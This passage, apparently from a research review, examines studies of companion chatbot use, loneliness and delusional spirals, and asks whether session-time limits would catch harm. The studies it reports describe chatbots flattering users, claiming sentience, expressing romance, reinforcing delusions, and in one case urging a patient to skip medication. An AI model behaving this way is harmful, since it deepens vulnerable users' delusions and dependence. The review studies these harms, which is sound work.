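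*People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, another summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives the link for companionship as the main motive as −0.47 and calls it a correlation. If that is correct, the shared variation would be 22%, far more than anything in the screen-time literature. But "main motive" is a yes-or-no answer, so the figure may instead be the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. If one user in eight gave companionship as the main motive, a difference of 0.47 would correspond to a correlation of only about −0.15, or 2.4% of the variation. Under either reading, the figure is about why people use chatbots and doesn't measure how long they chat.

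*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Its model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use all helped to explain it.

The word "directly" matters because the model also included problematic use. If long hours lead to problematic use, which then makes people lonely, including problematic use in the model can make hours look irrelevant even though they started the process. This matters less for choosing a warning sign than for finding a cause. The result suggests that if a provider already knows a person's use is problematic, counting their hours adds little information.

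Liu and colleagues also sorted their participants into seven types, including socially fulfilled people who were dependent on their chatbots and lonely people who used them moderately. A warning based on hours of use would miss the lonely moderate users and probably flag many of the fulfilled dependent ones. Whether it should flag the dependent users depends on whether dependence counts as a harm in someone whose life is otherwise going well.

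### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later, to find out how use and well-being change over time. The same team also recruited from Character.AI for the 2025 survey, so the two studies may share participants. The 2026 study measured well-being as the average of six answers, on satisfaction with life, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

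The main measure of use was "interaction intensity", which is based on seven questions. The researchers put the answers on a common scale and averaged them. Only one question is about time spent, in minutes per day. The others cover, for example, how many chatbots the person can discuss private matters with, whether chatting is part of their daily routine, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

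Time spent chatting has little effect on the intensity score, which averages the answers to seven questions. Someone who chats for more than three hours a day, the top answer, is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on that question. If they give average answers to the other six questions, their intensity score rises by only 2.2 ÷ 7, or 0.31. Someone who spends an average amount of time chatting but scores one standard deviation above the mean on each of the other six questions has their score rise by 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. The second person is therefore rated as a far more intense user, even though the typical answer on time at the first survey was somewhere around half an hour a day.

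Intensity at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.509). This standardized coefficient means that someone one standard deviation higher in intensity would be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower, after accounting for well-being at the start, intensity at follow-up and a few personal characteristics. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.06, so a link about as strong as the one between social media and depression in young people remains possible.

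More intense use at follow-up was associated with lower well-being at follow-up (β = −0.08, p = 0.025). Judging from the spread of the answers, intensity one standard deviation higher corresponds to well-being about a tenth of a point lower on the seven-point scale. People who were intense users at the start also tended to be intense users a year later (β = 0.42). The product of the two coefficients is −0.03, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a path from early use, through sustained use, to lower well-being.

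The second half of that path is weak evidence about which came first, because both measurements come from the same survey. A bad month could both lower a person's well-being and lead them to use Character.AI more often. The researchers tried to address this by replacing use at follow-up with simulated values for some point between the two surveys. The link stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated values moved closer to the first survey. A warning system can only use what is known at the time, and on this evidence, intensity of use is a weak indicator of how someone feels now and an even weaker predictor of how they will feel in a year.

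How long people had been using chatbots when the study began also did not detectably predict their well-being a year later (β = 0.02, p = 0.534).

Intensity was much better at predicting how people would later use the chatbot. People with higher intensity scores at the start used it more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32) and told it more about themselves (β = 0.28), even after the model controlled for how much they had done each before. The odds of still using Character.AI were also about twice as high for each additional standard deviation of intensity. So intense use may be an early sign that a relationship with a chatbot is deepening, though many such relationships may do no harm.

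### Less time with other people?

Zhang and colleagues believe that chatbots lower well-being by replacing human company. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person reported higher well-being (β = 0.14). According to the abstract, in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being.

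In-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link, which is too little to support "mainly". The path through in-person contact is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.024, while the whole link is about −0.08. The remaining −0.06 is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show that there is no remaining link. Among the 331 people who were still using the service, the remaining link was −0.11 and clearly significant.

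The researchers also asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, so they can't tell whether it fell, or whether people chatted more because they already spent less time with others. Being male (β = −0.22) was linked to less in-person time slightly more strongly than intense chatbot use was.

The ChatGPT trial is better evidence on this point because it measured socialization at both the start and the end. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that heavier users socialize less with other people, but they don't show why.

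### Who dropped out

Nearly 63% of the Character.AI participants did not return, in large part because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. The odds of returning also fell by about 37% with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, so the study lost many of the intense users who matter most in assessing a time limit.

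Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a standard statistical method that estimates how likely each person was to return for later surveys and adjusts the results accordingly. The method can't fully correct for reasons for dropping out that the researchers didn't measure. If some people stopped answering surveys because they were spending every night with a chatbot, or because they were in crisis, the true link between chatbot use and feeling worse could be stronger than the published one.

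People with higher well-being were also less likely to return for the second survey, so the drop in average life satisfaction over the year doesn't show how much individuals changed. The mean was 4.99 out of 7 for all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 for the 439 who returned.

Another year-long study, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), had a larger sample of more than 2,000 adults. It found that increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection.

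Some experiments even suggest a benefit. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that people who chatted daily with a caring AI companion for a week felt less lonely, though only temporarily. But in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive chatbot helped students no more than keeping a journal did.

### The effect sizes side by side

The table lists the main results and, for comparison, one from the screen-time research. Again, β² is only a rough guide to shared variation.

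| Study | What the researchers compared | Coefficient | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT trial | total time and change in socialization | r = −0.217 | 4.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one year | intensity at the start and well-being a year later | β = −0.03, not significant | 0.1% |
| Same | intensity and well-being, both at follow-up | β = −0.08 | 0.6% |
| Same, only people still using the service | intensity and well-being, both at follow-up | β = −0.12 | 1.4% |
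| Same, everybody | intensity and in-person time, both at follow-up | β = −0.17 | 2.9% |
| Same, everybody | well-being at the start and a year later | β = 0.75 | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, single survey | companionship as main motive and well-being | −0.47, unit unclear | – |
| Liu and colleagues, single survey | amount of use and loneliness | no direct link | – |
| Sanders and colleagues, young people | social media use and depression | r = 0.12 | 1.4% |

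How people had felt a year earlier was by far the best predictor of how they felt. A provider trying to predict which users will be unhappy next year would learn more from asking them six questions about their well-being today than from the intensity score.

The links with chatbot use are about as weak as those with social media. The strongest result for time alone, −0.217, comes from the trial, where people spent less time than in any of the other studies.

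That could be alarming. A narrow range of use can shrink a correlation, just as a narrow range of symptoms can. Suppose time varied five times as much among ordinary users as in the trial, and each extra minute went with the same loss of socialization. The correlation would then be

(5 × 0.217) ÷ √(1 + 0.217² × (5² − 1)) ≈ 0.74

in size, and a time limit would be an excellent alarm for people who are losing touch with others.

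The Character.AI study makes this unlikely. Its participants could report using the chatbot from under ten minutes to over three hours a day, but the link between intensity and in-person contact was only −0.17. The measures differ, so this isn't a strict test, but a relation as steep as 0.74 should have produced a much stronger link. More probably, the relation flattens after the first few minutes, or the trial's result partly reflects what kind of person kept talking to ChatGPT after the required five minutes.

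## Does the time spent cause the harm?

Heavier chatbot users tend to be slightly lonelier, and there are four possible explanations. The chatbot may harm them directly, the loneliness may have come first, or a confounder such as a divorce may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. The fourth is displacement, in which the chatbot does no harm in itself but takes up time users would otherwise have spent with people.

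All four look alike in a survey. They differ in what should happen when somebody's use changes:

| Explanation | If the person uses the chatbot less | If the person uses it more |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot harms them directly | less lonely, even if they spend the time alone | lonelier |
| Loneliness leads to use | no change, or lonelier if the chatbot was a comfort | no change, or less lonely |
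| Something else causes both | no change | no change |
| Displacement | sees more people, then less lonely (but not if television fills the gap) | sees fewer people, then lonelier |

Several of these can be true at once, as seems to happen with children's screen use. Long sessions could be a warning sign under any of the four, but shortening them would help only under the first and the last.

### Which comes first?

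In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tested which came first, loneliness or the use of chatbots for companionship. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

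People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey, or who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection, tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. Social use was linked to later answers only on the question about isolation.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable trait and therefore harder to shift than a feeling of isolation. That is reasonable, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. Analyses of this kind try to hold earlier isolation constant, but this one measured it with a single question. Among people who gave the same answer, some were surely lonelier than others. If the lonelier ones used chatbots more and also reported more isolation later, chatbot use would seem to cause isolation even if it had no effect. This problem should be smaller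 with a broader measure, and the effect was no longer detectable when the broader measure was used.

The surveys also asked about events that might cause both loneliness and chatbot use, such as moving house or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to come before a drop in social connection, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use. This counts against sudden upheavals as the hidden cause of both, but not against slower causes such as chronic illness.

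The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is firmer than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys. The researchers asked how often participants used chatbots, but not for how long.

### Giving people a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in satisfaction with their social lives. But only 155 people finished, so the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its results make large effects unlikely, but it could easily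 have missed small ones.

After one and two weeks, but not after three, the Replika group did score higher on one measure, "desire to socially connect" (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But the three questions ask whether the person currently wants or needs company, support, and someone to talk to, and a lonely person would say yes to all three.

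The chatbot was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. People who seek out a companion app may find it harder to stop using than the trial participants did.

In a registered trial described in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Fortune (2026) reports that they also spent less time with friends and family, even though they enjoyed the chats.

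If loneliness merely led people to chatbots, assigning the conversations at random would not have made anyone lonelier. The result fits direct harm and displacement about equally well. Fréget suggested to Fortune that a conversation might prolong someone's brooding and leave them less inclined to go out, which would combine the two. Participants knew what the researchers had asked them to do, so their expectations may have influenced their answers about loneliness. Expectations are less likely to explain the extra dinners alone, although participants reported those themselves too.

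Two differences between the studies could explain why Replika had no such effect. The French trial was larger and could detect smaller effects. It also required personal conversations, whereas the Replika users could talk about anything. If the second difference is the reason, the subject of the conversation mattered more than its length.

Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without one. De Freitas also helped run the week-long trial mentioned earlier, in which the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

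The effect of chatbot time probably also depends on what it replaces. The UBC trial asked 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. On these figures, students who replaced journaling with a chatbot would be no lonelier, but those who replaced texting a classmate would lose most of the benefit. De Freitas notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats, so the trial may overstate the advantage of texting a person.

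### Twenty sessions against one

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing more use with less. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults for a month-long trial with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday, 20 in all. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

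In this paper, "dose" means how strongly the researchers steered the chatbot towards building a relationship with the user, not how many minutes the user spent with it. They identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that goes with warmth, humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user. Adding this pattern (a steering vector) while the model writes makes it friendlier, and subtracting it makes it cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations.

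Everyone in the month-long trial had the same schedule of sessions, so the dose-response curves can't show the effect of time spent. They show that people liked moderately friendly models best and became most attached to them. The friendliest models scored lower on both measures.

In the first session, participants rated the friendly, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen a little for the friendly models and risen for the cold ones. The friendly models improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank too.

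Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Their ratings were about 6 points higher with the friendly models, and rose by 1.9 points a week across all models. But most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. Participants were then rating a bigger loss, so the rise doesn't show that attachment had been growing steadily all month.

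Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of a dependency forming, because their separation distress rose while their liking fell. This figure is weak evidence of dependency. Distress rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both, which is more than the 23% observed. In the randomized comparison, which is better evidence, about one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a friendly model rather than policy with a cold one.

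None of this had much effect on people's health over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact into two scores, for emotional and social health. People had nearly the same scores whether they used friendly or cold models. At the end of the month, those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

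The most direct evidence on time spent comes from comparing the two trials. If each session did some harm, people should have been worse off after 20 sessions than after one. Among people who talked about personal matters, emotional health after a month was about the same in both trials (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.07). Among people who talked about policy, it was slightly better after 20 sessions. The paper reports that difference as 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, but 0.09 is so far from the middle of the interval that one of the figures is probably a misprint.

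However, repeated use was associated with stronger attachment. At the end of each trial, participants could leave immediately or stay, without pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of staying were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Time spent may therefore affect attachment but not loneliness or depression.

Both comparisons have the same weakness. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, although they drew both groups from the same pool. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for a single conversation. The single-session group could also use other chatbots during the month, and about a third of the participants in the longer trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

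The amount of use was also small. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, so a month of use in this trial was about as long as a single session that would trigger a three-hour reminder.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can test what heavier use does by asking people who already use chatbots to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages, including those sent from other devices.

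Loneliness fell slightly more in the group that stopped for two weeks (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The coefficient is in standard deviations, so an effect this size would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

This is hard to explain if loneliness merely leads to chatbot use, or if something else causes both. It fits displacement fairly well. The people who stopped reported more in-person contact (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10). The gap in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, although the overall difference was not significant. Time spent working didn't change, so the extra contact apparently didn't replace work.

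Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came about through these changes. About a quarter was associated with more time socializing, and about half with greater satisfaction with social life. The estimates come from separate, exploratory analyses and may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

This happened even among people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes. Only 3.2% of the topics in their collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the chatbot. Displacement can therefore happen without long sessions. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe takes a minute, but it may replace a half-hour phone call to one's mother. The mother would then lose out too, a point Zhang and colleagues make about companion chatbots.

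But displacement can't explain all of the harm. It should most hurt people who have plenty of company to lose, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Displacement could explain this only if losing an hour with one of two friends hurts much more than losing an hour with one of twenty. Using a chatbot can also lead people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something irrelevant.

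The deactivation trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or for a day, and those who expected to feel less lonely may have reported what they expected. They also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on ChatGPT most. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying away and the one-day group $5.71. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the remaining participants may no longer have been fully comparable. Zhao and colleagues had also planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the effect they found. Significant results for effects smaller than a trial was designed to detect tend to be overestimates.

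At a follow-up two weeks later, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely (β = −0.16) and said they now used AI less. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in actual use. If people exaggerated how much they had cut back, they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt. However, people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported a better mood too, and these participants did not.

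### Daily time and tenure

The effect of giving up AI on loneliness did not detectably depend on how much time people had been spending with it each day (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). If time with a chatbot caused loneliness, the people who gave up the most time should have benefited most.

Tenure, the length of time a person had held an account, did make a difference (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). Stopping reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations among people with average tenure, by about 0.21 among those one standard deviation above the average, and by roughly zero among those one standard deviation below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. This would also fit with displacement by short questions, because a habit of asking ChatGPT first can take a year to form and still use only a few minutes a day.

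This weakens the case for a session timer. A timer would rate a newcomer's three-hour evening as riskier than the twenty minutes a day of someone who has used ChatGPT for three years, but the trial suggests that the long-term user would gain more from stopping.

However, the result for daily time is less certain than its p-value of 0.965 suggests. The figures for tenure imply a standard error of about 0.047. If the standard error for daily time is similar, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09. At the lower end, people one standard deviation above the average in daily time would benefit almost twice as much as the average participant. The two coefficients differ by 0.111, which is less than the margin of error for that difference (about 0.13, treating the estimates as independent), so the trial doesn't clearly show that tenure matters more than daily time.

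Participants also estimated their own daily time. Parry and colleagues found that such estimates correlate with logs at only about 0.38 for digital media in general. If the same holds for chatbots, a true coefficient of −0.09 for daily time would show up as about −0.03, far too small for this trial to detect. People probably remember when they opened an account better than how many minutes they chat, and that difference alone could make tenure look more important than daily time. A test that used logged minutes instead of estimates would be fairer.

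The researchers also did not randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT. People who signed up years ago may differ from recent users in age, occupation or personality, and any of these might explain why they gained more from a break.

Even a perfect measure of daily time would not show whether long sessions are harmful, because two hours a day can be one sitting or forty short visits. None of these trials randomly assigned people to long or short sessions with the same total time. Justifying a three-hour rule would require that comparison, which would be fairly easy to run with a chatbot that closes after a set number of minutes.

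How long someone has been a user can't readily replace session length as a warning sign either. Providers know this for every account, but it only increases, so a warning set at two years would eventually flag everyone who kept using the chatbot, including people who ask for one recipe a week.

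## How long were the conversations of people who were seriously harmed?

The surveys and trials so far mostly measured loneliness and attachment in ordinary users. People who become delusional or suicidal are much rarer, and a trial with a thousand participants may include none. Some researchers have therefore studied people who say a chatbot harmed them and looked back at how they had used it.

### Nineteen chat histories

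*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 people showed delusional thinking. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. One person planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

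The logs contain 391,562 messages, far too many to read closely, so the team wrote definitions of 28 features ("codes") that a message might have and got a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for them. The codes fall into five groups:

| Group | Codes | One of the codes | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattery and agreement) | 5 | chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
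| Delusional content | 8 | user expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages |
| Relationship | 5 | chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages |
| Mental health | 2 | user feels alone or cut off | 1.6% of user messages |
| Self-harm and violence | 8 | user expresses suicidal thoughts | 69 messages in total |

The percentages are averages across the 19 people, so the longest logs don't dominate them. They are probably too high, because in 280 randomly chosen messages, the model marked the feature it was checking for as present 49 times, while a majority of three human raters found it only 25 times. The model was much more accurate for some codes than others. In the full test, the raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages it had marked as the chatbot claiming to be sentient, but only 4 of the 13 it had marked for grand significance. Two of the researchers read all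 81 messages that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69.

### A median of 14 messages

The 19 people had 4,761 conversations between them. Half of these had 14 messages or fewer, counting the chatbot's replies. The mean was 82 messages because a few conversations were very long. The longest had 5,067 messages.

The totals per person are much more striking. The average is about 20,600 messages, but one person accounts for 31% of all messages, and the median is 12,062. The table below lists five of the 19 people, with letters added for reference. Its last column shows each person's total messages divided by the days between their first and last message.

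| Person | Messages | Conversations | Median length | Longest | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121,415 | 984 | 31 | 1,418 | 208 |
| B | 67,759 | 323 | 106 | 5,067 | 120 |
| C | 32,353 | 83 | 196 | 1,161 | 62 |
| D | 25,657 | 527 | 6 | 1,542 | 74 |
| E | 5,677 | 120 | 11 | 1,054 | 6 |

A chatbot that stepped in whenever a conversation reached 100 messages would have missed most of these conversations, including nearly all of D's. Many of the short ones were probably routine and harmless, but some may have been part of a delusion that continued across dozens of chats. One user had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another. A counter that tracks each conversation separately would restart at zero every time.

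The same limit does much better if we count messages or people. The shorter half of the conversations had at most 14 messages each, so together they held no more than about 33,000 messages, or 9% of the total. All 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 100 messages, and 18 of them had one of at least 433, so everyone would have reached the limit at some point. We can't tell from these logs how many unharmed users would also have reached it.

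A warning based on session length might have flagged some of these people early. Fourteen people submitted more than one conversation. For 12 of them, the longest conversation came in the first half of their chat history, and for four of those, it came in roughly the first 5%. But Moore and colleagues don't date the start of each delusion, so even a conversation near the beginning of the history could have come after the delusion began.

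None of these figures are in minutes. A conversation of 1,000 messages may have taken place over one weekend or in a thread that someone reopened every day for months. Many of the logs have timestamps, but the paper doesn't report any session lengths. We can roughly estimate A's daily time from their 208 messages a day, about 104 of which are their own. That comes to 52 minutes a day if each of A's messages takes 30 seconds, like those of the chatter in the earlier example, or almost three and a half hours if each takes two minutes.

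The paper gives dates for 11 people, and their median was 57 messages a day, including the chatbot's replies. Even at two minutes for each message the person wrote, that is just under an hour. On an average day, most of these people may not have come close to a three-hour limit. However, the averages cover periods of 11 months to almost three years, so they could easily include a few weeks of talking through the night.

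The message counts are also incomplete. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT stores a separate branch, and the researchers kept only one branch of each conversation. Five people submitted only one conversation each, which may have been a small part of what they wrote. These five conversations contain less than 1% of the messages.

There may also be a bias towards long logs. Someone who spent a year developing a new physics with ChatGPT has a dramatic story and a reason to join a support group, so researchers may be more likely to hear from them than from someone who became deluded over three evenings and recovered.

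Of the messages with a known model, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model notorious for flattery. People may use newer chatbots differently, but *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and found that current models still show many of the same behaviours.

### Did romance make the conversations longer?

Moore and colleagues also found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 1.5 times as long.

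This sounds as if declarations of love keep people talking. To see why it doesn't follow, we need to look at the equation. For each code, the researchers fitted

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed).

Raising e to the power β₁ gives a ratio, so a β₁ of 0.69 means twice as many messages remain. The last term is there because a message near the end of a conversation always has few messages after it.

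This term is a problem because it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. If a conversation has L messages and a fraction f of them have been sent, (1 − f) × L remain. For two messages with the same f, the ratio of messages remaining is therefore the ratio of the two conversations' total lengths.

Suppose one conversation has 1,000 messages and another has 500. If the user in the longer one declares their love at message 900, 100 messages remain. At the same relative position in the shorter one, message 450, 50 remain. The declaration seems to double the rest of the conversation, even though 900 of the 1,000 messages came before it. If the user had declared their love at message 100 instead, 900 messages would remain, compared with 450 in the shorter conversation, which is also a ratio of two.

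So the result mostly means that romantic messages occur in conversations that are long overall. Romance may prolong a conversation, or people may need several hundred messages before they say romantic things to a chatbot. The paper's abstract allows for both possibilities, but its conclusion states that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which the regression can't support.

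Differences between people could also produce the result. If one person has long conversations, many of them romantic, and another has short ones about other things, romance and length will be correlated even if neither person talks longer when the subject is love. The researchers widened their margins of error to account for similarities among messages from the same person, but their equation has no term for who is writing. Each message also counts as one observation, so the people with the longest logs have the most influence on the result.

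A better test would take the same person's conversations that had reached, say, message 100, and compare how much longer they continued when romance had just come up with how much longer they continued when it hadn't. The data for this already exist.

Whatever the explanation, longer conversations in these logs were more likely to include romance or claims of sentience. Counting messages would therefore have caught some of what a reader would have noticed, but it would also have missed a good deal. The 69 suicidal messages were a tiny fraction of the total, and only three of the 19 people wrote more than four of them.

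### What 185 accounts say about hours

A larger collection comes from the Human Line Project's website, where people described harm to themselves or to someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts from August 2025 to February 2026. The Human Line Project also gave logs to Moore and colleagues, so some people may be in both studies.

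Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and noted which features it clearly described. They found delusions in 55% of the accounts, and four relatives or friends described a death by suicide. The raters defined intensive use as chatting during most waking hours, or repeatedly for at least eight hours at a time or overnight, and found it in 22.7% of the accounts. They found loss of sleep in 15.7% and compulsive use in 13.0%.

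It would be easy to conclude that more than three quarters of these people did not use chatbots intensively. But the form for relatives and friends had no question about hours, so the raters could record intensive use only if the writer happened to mention it. The difference a question can make shows up in the other answers:

| Feature | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
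| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |

The second-hand form asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, and 84.4% of those accounts reported isolation. It did not ask about earlier diagnoses, and only 8.9% mentioned one, compared with 54.7% of first-hand accounts. Some of the differences between the two sets of accounts may be real, since relatives may be more likely to report severe cases. But it is hard to believe that people who write about themselves are six times as likely to have a diagnosis as people whose families write about them.

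The same caution applies to the three figures about use. Relatives mentioned long hours more often than users did, while users mentioned compulsive use more often. This may be because a husband can see his wife on her phone at four in the morning but can't see whether she has tried to stop. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome missing from an account may still have occurred. The 22.7% is therefore best read as a minimum for these 185 people, and the true share could be far higher.

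The definition is also very strict. Someone who chatted for four hours every evening would not count as an intensive user, even though they would have seen a three-hour reminder every day. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether three hours is a sensible limit.

For the 64 people with available data, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. Morrin and colleagues take this as a sign that risk may build up over sustained use. It might, but many unharmed people have also used ChatGPT for a year. The median length of symptoms was four months. Subtracting this from 12 months would not reliably show how long people had used chatbots safely beforehand, because the two medians come from largely different people. The figure for chatbot use is based mostly on first-hand accounts, while the figure for symptoms is based mostly on second-hand ones.

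### Psychiatric records

Medical records don't depend on people volunteering their stories, but they rarely include how many hours patients spent using chatbots. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, calls these cases the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only what staff had written down.

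Futurism reported that "particularly intensive, prolonged use" appeared to deepen these patients' symptoms. The Danish paper mentions intense or long use as a concern in its introduction, but its results contain no figures on duration, so it can't be evidence for a time limit.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 American patients and found 28 whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. They compared these patients with 17 others who had psychotic disorders but had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. About 61% of the first group were in their first psychotic episode, against 18% of the second. The stage of someone's illness may therefore be a useful clue, but this study doesn't report the time patients spent with chatbots either.

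Individual case reports do give hours, but the hours are hard to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months and later said she had stayed up talking to it for five hours at night. She arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, believing she had special powers. She was also lonely, had a family history of mood disorders, was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus. Any of these could have contributed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

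In another case, the heavy use seems to have come after the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with first-episode psychosis when his parents noticed that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot can't have caused the original psychosis if he began using it later, but it encouraged him to skip his medication. Several hours of use a day would have been a valuable warning sign for his doctors, who now recommend asking patients about hours of use, secrecy and reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

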